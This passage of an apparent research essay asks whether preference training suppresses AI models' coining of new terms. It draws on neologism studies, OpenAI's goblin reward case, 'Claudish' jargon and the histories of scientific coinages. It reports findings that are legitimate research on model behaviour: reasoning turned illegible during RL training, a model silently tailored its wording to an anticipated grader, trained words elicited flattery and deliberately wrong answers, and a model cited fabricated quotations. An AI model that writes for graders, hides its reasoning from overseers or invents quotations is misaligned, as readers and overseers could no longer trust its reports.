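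These results make it difficult to blame preference training as such for a model's failure to settle on names, because the same kind of algorithm produced conventions when the comparisons rewarded them. They are also relevant to the worry that a judge who compares single replies will miss the later benefit of a name. Vaduguru and colleagues compared only alternative messages for the same turn, with the earlier turns in view, and that was enough for the model to learn to build on what it had already said.

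Vaduguru and colleagues cite earlier findings that RLHF makes answers longer. If a reward model trained on ordinary preference data gives longer answers higher scores, it will score a full description above a short name every time the subject comes up. Adding comparisons from long conversations, where a judge can see whether the reader understood, might be enough to fix this.

However, the short names in these games are rarely new words. The speaker typically shortens a description to the ordinary words that still distinguish the target. Technical work also requires a convention to stay in use when the subject changes and to keep its meaning when someone applies it to a new case, and a game with four pictures tests neither.

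### Teaching a model a new word

A model has to learn a new term before it can keep using it, and assistants can learn terms from ordinary text to some extent. In another part of *KoAGE*, 13 proprietary models correctly defined 11% of Korean words that had appeared after their training data ended, and 31% when given one example sentence. They did much better when they only had to choose which of four expressions fitted a gap in a sentence, answering correctly 83% of the time.

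In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) taught a model new words more directly. A language model stores each token in its vocabulary as a list of numbers called an embedding. They added one token to the assistant version of Gemma 3 4B and adjusted only that token's embedding until the request "Give me a ~concept answer" produced answers of a particular kind, where "~concept" stands for the new word.

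The training examples defined the word. For instance, each example for a word meaning very short answers paired a question with a short answer to prefer and one of the model's usual long answers to reject. Training used a variant of DPO, with 2,100 examples for each word. Across seven concepts, including flattery, refusals and deliberately wrong answers, the new word moved the model an average of 92% of the way from its usual behaviour to the behaviour in the examples. The exception was a word for long answers, which moved it only 36% of the way.

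Hewitt and colleagues next asked Gemma what the new words meant. The training had included no definitions, yet Gemma described the word for wrong answers as marking responses with "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt". To test whether such descriptions were accurate, they had Gemini 2.5 Flash condense Gemma's answers to a dozen questions into one instruction, then gave Gemma that instruction in place of the new word. On average, the instruction produced 83% of the intended change, nearly as much as the word itself.

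This check is valuable because a plausible definition can be wrong. The model had learned one word that made it use "like" constantly, but its description of the word produced only 32% of that effect, so it could follow the concept much better than it could explain it. A synonym that looks wrong can also work. For a word that meant single-sentence answers, Gemma offered the synonym "lack". Asking for "a lack answer" cut Gemma's responses from about 43 sentences to 16 and also shortened those of a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, so "lack" had a meaning for both models that English speakers would not guess.

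A fully trained assistant can therefore learn a new word's meaning through a single embedding, with the rest of the model unchanged, and then act on that meaning and often describe it. This should not have worked so well if preference training had damaged the model's ability to handle new words. But most of the concepts were hardly new, since English already has words like "short" and "flattering", and the embedding may have done little more than act as a synonym for them.

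The hardest concept they tried, which no ordinary word describes, is more informative. They trained a word for answers to which Gemini would assign a higher probability than to a reference answer. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time when the prompt used the new word and 28% of the time when it gave five examples instead. They trained this word together with words for short answers and for answers containing numbers, and Gemma could follow requests that combined these words, though less reliably.

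Combining learned words doesn't always work. Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025, *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*) taught Mistral 7B one word for short answers and another for answers suited to children. Used alone, the word for children's answers achieved 69% of the intended change, but it achieved only 23% when the prompt used both words. This may be because they trained the two words separately.

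None of this shows whether a model would coin a word on its own, because the researchers chose the concepts, wrote the examples and added the words. Hewitt and colleagues also prevented the model from writing the new words. In *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, Hewitt writes that researchers can't yet say under what conditions a model becomes able to describe a word it has learned, and suggests that this ability may be weaker for concepts less closely tied to particular words.

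Park and colleagues let their model write the new words, and it occasionally invented others. When asked to describe answers suited to children, it produced "mutexpoitary" and "poornessily", and defined the second as making things simple and easy for everyone to understand. They suspect that these were failed attempts at the word they had taught it, and that it failed because that word had never appeared in an answer during training. Most ways of counting coinages would have accepted "poornessily", because it was a new form and its definition fitted the concept.

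## The vocabulary of models in public use

Chatbot users have noticed verbal habits that no researcher was testing for. ChatGPT overused "delve", later versions of it kept mentioning goblins, and in 2026 Anthropic's Claude models became known for their own jargon. Unlike the naming games and simulated communities, these cases involve finished models doing ordinary work for real readers. But nobody outside the companies can compare a public model with a copy that had no preference training. A new release also usually changes the training data, the training method and the standing instructions together, so it is hard to tell which one changed the vocabulary.

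### "Delve" and 20 other words

The words "delve", "intricate" and "underscore" now appear in scientific abstracts far more often than they did a few years ago. In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2025) developed a method for identifying words whose rise in abstracts probably comes from scientists using language models, and found 21, including "delve". They then tried to find out why models overuse these words in particular.

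Juzek and Ward found no evidence that the models' architecture, the choice of algorithms or the training data was the cause. Their comparisons between models were consistent with RLHF playing a part. In their exploratory online study, people seemed to react differently to "delve" than to the other words, perhaps because they already knew it as a sign of AI writing. If so, we can learn little from their reactions about how raters felt about the word when OpenAI was training the first ChatGPT models. When Juzek and Ward later left out notorious words like "delve", they found at most a slight preference for the rest.

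The argument that RLHF is the cause therefore rests partly on ruling out other causes, and Juzek and Ward say that the companies' secrecy makes those hard to investigate. For example, OpenAI has not published the example answers it used for SFT, so outsiders would have trouble finding out whether the people who wrote them often used "delve".

All 21 are ordinary English words, so this case is only indirectly relevant to coinage. It shows that models can make an uncommon word common enough to change how scientists write.

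### How a reward spread "goblin"

OpenAI had much better evidence about an odd word in its own models because it could search its training records. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the models began putting goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175% and its use of "gremlin" by 52%, which did not look alarming at the time. A few months later, with GPT-5.4, the company and its users noticed a much bigger increase.

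The creatures appeared mostly in conversations where the user had chosen the "Nerdy" personality, whose instructions called for "playful use of language". Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". That is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

The instructions could explain some of this. To look for another cause, OpenAI compared outputs a model had produced during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same tasks that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style stood out. It tended to score the outputs with these words higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets, whereas a reward unaffected by the words would have done so in about half. OpenAI does not give the size of the advantage, but training can turn even a small one into a strong habit if the reward favors the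 same words often enough.

Training applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but creature words increased by nearly the same proportion with and without them. OpenAI thinks a feedback loop made this worse: the model mentioned goblins more often because those outputs scored well, some of its outputs became SFT examples, and training on those examples strengthened the habit. The SFT data for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and further searching found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Most uses of "frog" were legitimate, so a simple word count would have wrongly identified it as another of the model's habits.

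OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and creature words became less common in GPT-5.4's responses. OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. By then it had already started training GPT-5.5, which never had a Nerdy personality but still mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI added an instruction in Codex, its coding tool, telling GPT-5.5 not to mention these creatures.

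This is the best-documented case of a reward changing a public model's vocabulary. It shows that a reward for style can spread odd vocabulary as well as remove it, and that the vocabulary can reach users who never asked for the style. It isn't a controlled experiment, and OpenAI did not describe training a second model without the reward to see if the goblins would disappear. OpenAI also did not say whether human judgments lay behind the reward, so we can't conclude that raters like mentions of goblins.

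"Goblin" is an old word, but a coined term could spread in the same way if it happened to appear in a few high-scoring answers, and it could easily spread without its definition. The filter that removed the goblins could also remove a new term, because it matches words regardless of whether they are useful.

### Claudish

People have nicknamed the style of Anthropic's recent models "Claudish". In the University of Waterloo's *Q and A with the Experts*, the computer scientist Yuntian Deng describes it as compact technical vocabulary packed into very short statements about fairly complicated relationships. His examples include "load-bearing", "gated on" and "byte-identical". A load-bearing assumption is one that the rest of an argument depends on, as a floor depends on the wall that holds it up. A release gated on a test can't go ahead until the test passes.

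Deng built a translator for Claudish after he noticed that Claude kept using the same expressions. He found that many already existed in technical fields he didn't know well. Claude can draw on the terminology of more fields than any one person could, so a reader may easily mistake a borrowed word for an invented one. User complaints therefore exaggerate how many words and expressions Claude coins. Deng also says that he and others in the technology industry now use some of these expressions themselves, so a few are becoming conventions among people.

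Borrowed words can still be uninformative if the model uses them loosely. mcp.directory's *Stop Claude from inventing jargon* says that Claude puts undefined compound words into specifications, chat messages and descriptions of code changes. Its examples include "clique" for a group and "fan out" for anything asynchronous, meaning work that a program starts without waiting for it to finish. But a clique in mathematics is a group whose members are all connected to one another, and to fan out is to send work to several places at once. A model that calls every group a clique makes the reader deal with an unfamiliar word without conveying the specific meaning that makes the word useful.

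A Reddit thread about the habit drew more than 700 upvotes and 376 comments in its first day, according to mcp.directory, a site that offers templates for fixing it. The upvotes show that the habit annoys many people, but they don't measure how often it happens. Some complaints are about labels whose meaning can't be recovered. One user reported that Claude Opus used the term "rotation slabs" when discussing a program's logs. The user switched to another model without asking what the term meant.

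Claude also coins whole phrases. The online forum essay *Why does Claude seem to make abstract things into actors* collects phrases from its author's conversations with Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. It gives a literal translation of each, shortened here.

| Claude's phrase | Plain meaning |
|---|---|
| "Tasks wearing a question's clothes" | Tasks phrased as questions |
| "The run day speaks first" | Running a particular task takes priority |
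| "The files argue back, the talk doesn't" | Written files can contradict a discussion |
| "Build instruments that would rather die than guess" | Build tools that fail fast |

According to the essay, Claude treats abstract things as characters because this expresses compactly how they are related. The essay's literal translations are much longer, but they are longer than they need to be. "The prompt will lag the disk, the disk will not lie to you" is 13 words. "Trust the disk, because the prompt may be out of date" is 11, and readers don't have to work out what it means.

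The last phrase in the table is even harder to defend, because programmers already say "fail fast" for a tool that stops at the first sign of trouble. Claude replaced this short, established term with a new, longer metaphor for the same concept. Some of the other phrases may have made more sense in context. "The run day", for example, sounds like something the user and the model had been discussing for a while.

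A reader's comment on the essay offers a more charitable interpretation. Models learn to solve problems within a single working session, so perhaps they develop abstractions that only need to last that long. A mathematician's new terms, by contrast, have to make sense to colleagues and remain usable after months of interruptions. This is speculation, but it would explain how a label could be useful to the model and baffling to everyone else.

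### Invented jargon in long training runs

The strangest vocabulary appeared in text that users normally don't see. Anthropic reviewed several hundred thousand transcripts from reinforcement learning for its *System Card* (2026) on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Other Claude models summarised the transcripts and flagged surprising behaviour, and researchers then read summaries and related transcripts. In a few training environments, the model's reasoning became illegible over long runs, with invented jargon, odd punctuation and emojis. It typically went back to more normal language shortly before it used a tool or replied to a person.

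The worst case was a card puzzle. Near the end of training, in most episodes with long reasoning, the model's reasoning started out understandable and gradually became incomprehensible. The extract Anthropic published consists mainly of card symbols, arrows and hyphenated fragments. It also includes a German swear word and rows of skulls where a plan fails.

A reader can decode parts of the extract with some guesswork. The model seems to be allowed to set aside three cards at a time. It uses "celled" for a card it has set aside and "celling" for setting one aside. A card's "window" is apparently the stretch of moves for which it stays set aside. The skulls appear when the windows of four cards overlap and the plan needs four spaces.

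If this reading is right, "window" is a new term for a concept that matters for solving the puzzle, and the model applies it to several cards, apparently in the same sense. The model doesn't define its puzzle jargon for the reader, and during training it had no reader to define it for. One extreme extract can't show how often the terms were this useful, and Anthropic describes some passages of the model's reasoning as almost completely illegible.

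The system card also has evidence about text that people did read. Pilot users inside and outside Anthropic reported "dense, difficult-to-follow writing in places" and said that the model volunteered fewer explanations of its work. Anthropic adds that none of the pilot feedback was completely new compared with earlier models. In *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, its guide for developers, Anthropic says the model can work on its own for hours, which gives it plenty of time to invent labels. The guide warns that after many tool calls the model can produce "dense shorthand with references to thinking the user never saw", and suggests telling it not to use "labels you made up while working".

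### Does unread text drift?

One explanation for the jargon is that text drifts when nobody judges it, as with a model's reasoning in RLVR. This fits well with the strange language appearing late in training and during long runs. It also fits with the model returning to normal language before a reply, since other training would have rewarded readable replies.

Drift alone doesn't explain why the problem was limited to a few environments, when the model presumably produced unjudged reasoning in many others. The card puzzle may have been different because it involves tracking dozens of similar moves, and a short name for each situation saves a lot of repetition. If shorthand helped the model solve more puzzles, training would have reinforced it. Someone could test this by translating the working into plain English partway through and checking whether the model still solves the puzzle. If the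 jargon is just drift, the translation shouldn't matter much.

Neither version directly explains Claudish, because people do read and judge the replies. Both need the further assumption that habits from the working spill over into the replies, as the goblins spilled over from one personality to the others. The warning in Anthropic's guide describes what such a spillover would look like. So does a comment from Craig Falls of the trading firm Jane Street, who found that earlier models "became hard to follow the longer they worked". He is quoted in *Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 Capabilities*, a review on the same forum as the essay.

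There are several rival explanations:

- Judges may have rewarded the style. Anthropic's crowd workers do "preference selection", and terse, technical prose can look expert in a quick comparison. The trouble is that people strongly disliked needless jargon when researchers tested it, although reward models were nearly indifferent.
- The model may partly be writing for an automated grader. Anthropic found signs in the model's internal activity that it sometimes considers how it might be graded, almost always without mentioning this. These considerations affected its wording, for example by making it stress that it was following instructions.
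- The style may come from imitation. Anthropic's training mix includes text generated by other models, so one model's pet phrases could pass to the next. This could explain how a habit persists but not how it began.
- Some of the density may come from instructions. Breunig (2026), in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, examined the standing instructions that Anthropic gives Claude before a user types anything. Those for Fable 5 told it to avoid bullet points in reports and explanations. Breunig thinks this is partly why the model wrote what amounted to bulleted lists without the bullets, with short, curt points squeezed into dense paragraphs.

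Spillover seems the best explanation for writing that gets worse during a long session, because raters' tastes and standing instructions should affect the first reply about as much as the hundredth. But some users see Claudish in first replies, and the rival explanations account for those at least as well. Deng's description also covers coding agents other than Claude's, which suggests that the cause isn't specific to Anthropic's instructions. These explanations are compatible, and nobody outside the company has the data to say how much each contributes.

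The reasoning text still gives some support to one version of the suppression view. The same model invented terms freely where only the result counted, and mostly stopped when it addressed a person. Whatever taught it to switch registers made it coin fewer words in its replies. It may still have had the concepts, because it could have described a card's "window" in a plain phrase. A good test of whether training for readers removes anything besides jargon would be to check whether distinctions made in the reasoning also appear in the reply.

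### Plainer writing in Fable 5.1

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026, less than three months after Fable 5. Boris Cherny, the creator of its coding tool Claude Code, said that the company had heard users' feedback and was "actively working on reducing Claude-speak". *Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 Capabilities* quotes him as saying that version 5.1 had made "solid progress".

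Most of the users quoted in that review agreed. One was pleased to no longer have to ask the model to rewrite its answers without "dead prose" and aphorisms. Falls found that Fable 5.1 stayed readable over long tasks, where the older models had been worst. Another user said the model tended to use simpler sentences but not to give shorter responses. The reviewer thought the Claudisms had improved but that some were "very much still there".

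The technology publication Every tested Fable 5.1 for about a week before its release. Anthropic provided access but had no input on the review. The first message Every's chief executive sent to colleagues was "I can actually understand what it's saying." On Every's writing tests, Fable 5.1 had fewer typical signs of AI writing than any other model. Its text read at a seventh-grade level, one grade below Fable 5 and two below OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

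The grade level is weak evidence about jargon because such formulas usually count the length of words and sentences. "The run day speaks first" would get a low grade level even though its meaning is unclear. In a more relevant test, Every asked models to fill in a missing passage of an essay by defining "AI slop", and plainer writing went with a better explanation of the term. Fable 5.1 scored higher than any other model Every had tried. Its passages made one point per paragraph and stayed closer to the essay than those of Fable 5 and Opus 5, which tended to infer things the essay didn't contain.

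Every called Fable 5.1 the strongest model it had tested at extending an argument but below average at compressing one. This weakness is roughly the opposite of what people disliked about Claudish. Fable 5.1 also made mistakes that plain English doesn't prevent. In one task, five of the 27 quotations Every could check weren't in the source material.

None of these reviewers counted undefined terms before and after the change, so the evidence that this model uses fewer invented words is testimony. Much of that testimony comes from people who had complained about the previous models and had little reason to praise this one. Some of the praise, including Falls's, came from customers' statements about the launch and deserves less weight.

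The cause is also uncertain, because Anthropic changed the system prompt along with the model. Breunig, working from a copy in a public collection of leaked prompts, found that the new prompt relaxed the rule against bullet points. It also told Claude to avoid "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward", which he thinks were either hard to train out or noticed too late. Avoiding these words can't explain a fall in jargon, because all three are ordinary English. The change to the bullet-point rule might explain some of the improvement in readability.

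Instructions can't account for all of the change in prose. When the company Every ran Fable 5.1 in its office assistant with instructions written for Opus 5, Fable 5.1 still got a better writing score than Opus 5. The instructions were the same, so the improvement must come from the model. The test doesn't show what changed in the model, and it compares Fable 5.1 with Opus 5, not with Fable 5. The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 gives no reason for the change. New preference comparisons, better SFT examples, a penalty on jargon during reinforcement learning, or filtered data like OpenAI's could each have produced it.

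If the complaints led to the plainer prose, as Cherny's statement suggests, then human feedback reduced a model's coined and unexplained vocabulary, as the suppression view holds, and readers gained from it. Users mostly lost phrases that they hadn't been able to understand, so "suppression" makes the change sound worse than it was. The model's ideas may not have suffered either. Marquis Wong of the trading firm IMC said that on one research task Fable 5.1 found a kind of solution that his firm had not seen from other models or from human researchers, though this is again a customer's statement, and it covers a single task.

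These complaints also differ from the one-off comparisons used in preference training. The people who complained about "load-bearing" had read it hundreds of times, often at the end of a long session when they needed to know what the model had done. They could tell a label was empty because they had tried to use it. A company that trains on this kind of feedback has a better chance of removing empty labels while keeping useful terms, provided it doesn't penalise every unfamiliar word.

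Anthropic has continued to adjust how its models report to people. Its *Prompting best practices* lists "user-facing progress updates" among the changes in Fable 5.2, but this could mean more frequent updates, shorter ones or clearer ones. Someone could test whether the vocabulary has changed again by giving Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 the same long tasks and instructions, then asking readers to mark every term they couldn't define from the reply.

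## How new scientific terms have won acceptance

A judge in preference training sees a new term once or twice before choosing between responses. For a few terms in the history of science, we know both how the first readers reacted and what later became of the term. If first readers usually liked the terms that proved useful, training a model on immediate approval should do little harm to its vocabulary.

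### "Anode", "cathode" and "ion"

In early 1834 the physicist Michael Faraday was writing up experiments in which he broke liquids into their elements by passing electricity through them. Other researchers called the places where the electricity entered and left "poles", a word that suggested these places attracted the elements as a magnet attracts iron. But Faraday believed that the force acted inside the liquid. He wrote in *Experimental Researches in Electricity* (1834) that he found it very hard to state his results correctly in words that implied the theory he was rejecting.

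With help from his friend Dr Nicholl, Faraday replaced "pole" with "electrode" and called a substance that an electric current breaks up an "electrolyte". He still needed names for the two surfaces where the current enters and leaves the liquid. On 24 April 1834 he wrote to William Whewell, a Cambridge polymath whom colleagues consulted about naming problems. He asked for a pair of names that did not depend on any theory of electric currents, because he expected physicists to abandon the existing one soon. Their letters mention eight pairs.

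| Names | Origin | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| eisode, exode | Greek for a way in and a way out | Implied a current flowing in one direction |
| eastode, westode; oriode, occiode | English and Latin for east and west | Faraday understood that no scholar would tolerate them |
| anatolode, dysiode | Greek for sunrise and sunset | Faraday went on looking for something better |
| dexiode, skaiode | Greek for right and left | Too long in compounds |
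| voltode, galvanode | The scientists Volta and Galvani | Arbitrary, and hard to tell apart |
| alphode, betode | The first two Greek letters | Arbitrary, and likely to seem affected |
| anode, cathode | Greek for a way up and a way down | Readers took "anode" to mean "no way" |

Faraday raised a last objection in a letter to Whewell of 3 May 1834. He liked the sound of "anode" and "cathode", but everyone he had shown them to had at first misread "anode". He put "dexiode" and "skaiode" in his proofs instead. He was not happy with their compounds either, and thought it better to offer no new word than one unlikely to "enter into common use".

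Whewell told Faraday to ignore the misreading. The people who made it knew that "an-" means "without" in words like "anarchy", but they did not know enough Greek to see that "anodos" means "a way up". Whewell also proposed "anion", "cation" and "ion" for the substances that travel to the two surfaces, which Faraday had been calling "zetodes". Whewell predicted that such short words would be universally accepted within a fortnight.

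Meanwhile Faraday had sent Whewell "voltode" and "galvanode", along with Nicholl's "alphode" and "betode". Whewell objected in a letter to Faraday of 6 May 1834 that these names marked a difference but, unlike "up" and "down", did not express an opposition. He admitted that "ions" would "sound a little harsh at first".

Faraday wrote to Whewell on 15 May 1834 that the new names had met "hot objections" in London, which melted away when he held up "the shield of your authority". The words were the same, and the objectors had learned only that a famous scholar was behind them. A judge comparing two anonymous answers doesn't have that information.

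Faraday still had reason to listen to his readers. Complaints about length and sound led him to replace "skaio-stecheon", his name for one class of the travelling substances, with "cation". Those faults would have inconvenienced every later user, whereas each reader would misread "anode" only once, and Faraday dealt with that in a footnote giving the Greek. A vote on first impressions counts both kinds of problem together.

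The word "ion", introduced in 1834, took decades to win acceptance. Whewell himself suggested replacing it with "stechion" that December. *Laws of electro-chemical decomposition*, an 1868 chapter by the physicist John Tyndall available online at Bibliomania, reports that "electrode" and "electrolyte" were in general use, "anode" and "cathode" somewhat less so, and "ion" less still. A count of uses that year would have ranked "ion" among Faraday's least successful terms. It became indispensable only after Svante Arrhenius argued in the 1880s that dissolved salts are already split into charged particles before any current flows.

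The words also stayed in use after people dropped a distinction they were meant to mark. Faraday defined the anode as a surface of the liquid, distinct from the electrode touching it. But in his letter of 6 May, Whewell had already described "anode" and "cathode" as terms for the two electrodes, and a few pages after his own definition Faraday wrote of "the anode, or positive electrode". Tyndall used the word the same way, and so do modern textbooks. Someone who tracked only the word would record a complete success and miss that the concept changed almost at once.

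In an 1881 lecture, *The Modern Development of Faraday's Conception of Electricity*, the physicist Hermann von Helmholtz gave a general reason for such trouble. He said that every reform of basic principles introduces new abstract ideas that readers don't grasp at first. He thought that an original thinker often finds it easier to discover a new truth than to work out why others can't follow it. If he was right, early readers are least reliable when they judge the most important new terms.

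### "Entropy" and "gene"

Rudolf Clausius coined "entropy" in 1865 for a quantity he had been writing as S, which never decreases in an isolated system. He built the word from the Greek for "transformation" and made it resemble "energy" because he thought the two quantities were closely related. The obvious German name was "transformation content", by analogy with the heat and work content of a body. But in a passage quoted by Today in Science History, Clausius explained that he preferred to take such names from ancient languages, so that every modern language could adopt them unchanged.

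This choice made the term less clear at first. A German reader could have partly guessed the meaning of "transformation content", but "entropy" gives almost no help. Within three years the Scottish physicist Peter Guthrie Tait had praised the word but used it to mean the opposite, energy that is still available to do work. James Clerk Maxwell also adopted the word, with Tait's meaning, in his *Theory of Heat* (1871) and corrected the mistake in a later edition.

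Clausius coined "disgregation" three years before "entropy", to describe how far the molecules of a body are separated from one another. In the translation given in *Rudolf Clausius (1822-1888)*, he defined entropy as the sum of a body's disgregation and the transformation value of its heat. Only historians now use "disgregation", while "entropy" has spread to other fields. Ludwig Boltzmann reinterpreted entropy in terms of the number of ways molecules can be arranged, and in 1948 Claude Shannon gave the name to a measure of uncertainty in messages. Some preference-training methods include a bonus for entropy in Shannon's sense.

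The Danish botanist Wilhelm Johannsen had a problem much like Faraday's. He wanted a word for whatever in the egg and sperm determines inherited traits, without assuming what it was. Hugo de Vries's "pangene" recalled Darwin's theory that particles from all over the body collect in the reproductive cells, so in *Elemente der exakten Erblichkeitslehre* (1909) Johannsen kept only the last syllable. Two years later he recommended "gene" as "a very applicable little word" that combined easily with others.

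"Gene" also replaced "factor" gradually. Thomas Hunt Morgan's group, whose fruit fly experiments placed genes on chromosomes, still mostly wrote "factor" in their 1915 textbook. Morgan called his 1926 book *The Theory of the Gene*. Biologists later identified genes with stretches of DNA, and then had to revise that definition too. The word survived these changes partly because Johannsen had assumed so little about what a gene was. If a judge had asked him for a more informative name, that name might soon have been wrong.

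### "Scientist"

Readers easily understood the word "scientist" but objected to it for other reasons, and in Britain the objections continued for more than a century.

Whewell put the word "scientist" into print in 1834, in a review of a book by the mathematician Mary Somerville. He complained that chemists, mathematicians and physicists were drifting apart and had no common name. The blogger pballew (2011) quotes his account of a meeting that had tried to find one. "Philosophers" seemed too wide and too lofty, and "savans" rather presumptuous. An "ingenious gentleman", probably Whewell himself, suggested "scientist" by analogy with "artist", but this was "not generally palatable". The review also included the suggestion "nature-poker", which the University of Kent's *Whewell and the coining of 'scientist' in the Quarterly Review* describes as presumably not very serious.

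The historian Melinda Baldwin traces the later history of "scientist" in The Conversation's *How man of science was dumped in favour of scientist*. Americans had adopted the word by the 1870s, but most British researchers preferred "man of science", which matched the respected "man of letters". In 1894 the editor of a popular science magazine asked eight prominent men for their views. Seven replied, and they opposed "scientist" by five to two. Thomas Huxley found the word about as unpleasant as "electrocution".

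If developers had trained a model on that vote with β at 0.1, the odds of the model choosing "scientist" over its rival would have fallen by a factor of about 9,500. Seven letters are a very small sample, but the calculation shows that training on a clear majority preference can nearly eliminate a word that another population already finds useful. Alfred Russel Wallace, another of the seven, called "scientist" a "very useful American term".

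In 1924 the physicist Norman Campbell asked *Nature* to stop avoiding the word "scientist". The editor consulted researchers, many of whom now thought the word normal. Others disliked it, including the zoologist E. Ray Lankester, who feared that any "Barney Bunkum" could claim such a vague title. The editor decided to let contributors use the word, but his staff would not. The Royal Society and Cambridge University Press also rejected it, and British usage changed only after the Second World War.

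Some of this resistance was about status. Lankester objected, reasonably, that "zoologist" conveys more than "scientist". But the need for a general word had grown, and Campbell pointed out that "man of science" was offensive to the increasing number of women in research. *Whewell, Gender and Science* (Ellis, 2024) rejects the popular story that Whewell coined "scientist" as a gender-neutral term in Somerville's honour, and shows that his views of women in science were conventional for his time. One of the word's main advantages came from a social change that no judge in 1834 could have taken into account.

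### Two less successful words

Some of Whewell's terms failed. In 1837 he coined "palaetiology" for the sciences that reconstruct the past from present evidence. His main examples were geology and the comparative study of languages, according to *William Whewell and Palaetiology*. Dresow (2023) counts the term among Whewell's duds. It probably failed because it was hard to pronounce; Dresow gives the pronunciation as "pale-eat-ee-ology".

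The concept was good. Whewell argued in 1847 that these sciences would throw light on one another if people studied them together, and Tanghe recently followed a version of that advice in *The Fate of William Whewell's Four Palætiological Domains*. Scholars can discuss the same group as "historical sciences", so the idea survived without the word. A judge who rejected "palaetiology" on sight would have been right about the name, but a training process that lowers the probability of the whole answer containing it could make the idea rarer too.

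The failure of "palaetiology" limits how much we can attribute to Whewell's authority, which had silenced the critics of "anode". Whewell himself had given Faraday a better explanation, that people soon get over awkward words if the words express important laws. Faraday later stated quantitative laws of electrolysis, and readers who wanted to use those laws kept meeting his terms. "Palaetiology" was at least as awkward, but it named a classification, which readers could accept or ignore without using the word.

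"Consilience" is harder to classify. Whewell used the word for cases where an explanation devised for one kind of fact turns out to explain another kind. Philosophers of science discussed it, but the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould, quoted by Carey, regretted that this "lovely and deserving term" had never caught on. According to an account quoted in *Morning name* (Zwicky, 2021), the wider public first met the word in 1998, when the biologist E. O. Wilson used it as the title of a book about uniting the sciences and the humanities. Dresow lists it among Whewell's successes. It could reasonably count as a failure in 1990 and a modest success ten years later, with a broader meaning than Whewell gave it.

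### How often new labels and ideas are taken up

Famous words are a poor guide to how a typical new label fares. In *The Growth of Acronyms in the Scientific Literature*, Barnett and Doubleday (2020) searched more than 24 million titles and 18 million abstracts published between 1950 and 2019 and found over a million different acronyms. About 79% appeared fewer than ten times in the whole collection, and only about 2,000, or 0.2%, were in regular use.

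Acronyms are a special case, because an acronym can be forgotten while the phrase it shortens, and the concept, stay in use. But authors coin acronyms for the reason people give for coining terms generally, which is to avoid repeating a long description. Other authors almost never find these acronyms worth keeping, so a new label in a paper is nearly always useless.

Established jargon also seems to put readers off. Martínez and Mammola (2021), in *Specialized Terminology Reduces the Number of Citations of Scientific Papers*, studied 21,486 articles about caves, a subject that brings together biologists, geologists and archaeologists who don't share a vocabulary. Papers with a higher proportion of jargon in the title and abstract received fewer citations. This correlation doesn't establish the causal claim in the title, since a paper on a narrow subject will tend to have both more jargon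 and fewer potential readers. Still, it is plausible that jargon puts readers off, as they suggest, because people decide whether to go on reading by making a quick judgment of the title and abstract, much like a rater's.

Neither study tests whether quick judgments miss valuable work, but Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017) come closer in *Bias against Novelty in Science*. They measured the novelty of research articles published in 2001 by looking in the reference lists for pairs of journals that no earlier paper had cited together, giving more weight to pairs with little in common. Highly novel papers were less likely than others to be among the most cited over the first few years, but more likely to be in the top 1% over a longer period.

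We would expect this pattern if immediate approval undervalues new ideas. The citation counts of novel papers also varied more, so the advantage came with greater risk. The extra citations came from outside the authors' own fields. If the same is true of new terms, choosing expert judges from the field concerned might help less than hoped. However, an unusual set of references is only a rough sign of a new idea and doesn't show whether the paper introduced a term.

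Hofstra and colleagues (2020), in *The Diversity–Innovation Paradox in Science*, used a measure closer to concepts. They followed about 1.2 million people who received US doctorates between 1977 and 2015, and counted the first time a thesis linked two concepts as a novel contribution. Students from groups that were underrepresented in their fields introduced such links at a higher rate, but other researchers took up their links less often. Some of that gap may be due to which concepts the students linked. If the rest is due to how researchers responded to who the students were, it is the effect Faraday saw when he mentioned Whewell's name, on a much larger scale. In that case, uptake by experts is a flawed measure of an idea's worth even over many years.

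### New concepts in old words

All these histories concern words that look new, but most new concepts don't get such a word. In its review of earlier work, *Word reuse and combination support efficient communication of emerging concepts* (Xu, Kemp and colleagues, 2024) describes reusing an existing word and combining existing words as the most common ways of naming something new. "Mouse" for the computer device is an example of reuse, and "spreadsheet" is a combination. Borrowed words such as "tofu" and invented words such as "quark" are less common.

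Xu and colleagues then asked whether the names that entered English, French and Finnish over the past century were good ones. They imagined a speaker who knows the new name and a listener who doesn't. The listener guesses at the meaning from the existing senses of the word or its parts, and gives more probability to concepts close to those senses. The cost of a name combines two quantities:

cost = −log₂(probability the listener gives to the intended concept) + weight × length of the name

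Reused words are short but harder for a listener to interpret, while compounds are longer and usually more informative. Xu and colleagues tested how well real names balance length and informativeness by replacing each one with near-synonyms. For example, they replaced "locker", for a trunk that holds personal belongings, with "deedbox" or "strongbox". On average, the real names were more efficient than these substitutes and much more efficient than random ones. Literal names, such as "birthday card", were more efficient than figurative ones, such as "dish" for an aerial.

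This supports using approval as a filter. The measure describes someone seeing a name for the first time, and the names that lasted were mostly ones that such a person could easily work out. A judge who preferred transparent names would often have chosen the name that lasted.

This evidence has two limits. The researchers generated the substitutes, which had never competed for use, so the comparison leaves out the real rivals that lost. The data also contain only reused words and compounds of existing words, which excludes coinages such as "anode", "entropy" and "gene". These would all do badly on this measure, because a listener who doesn't know Greek couldn't guess their meaning. Xu and colleagues also found individual names that were no better than random ones, and suggest that a name can win by becoming common before a more efficient one appears.

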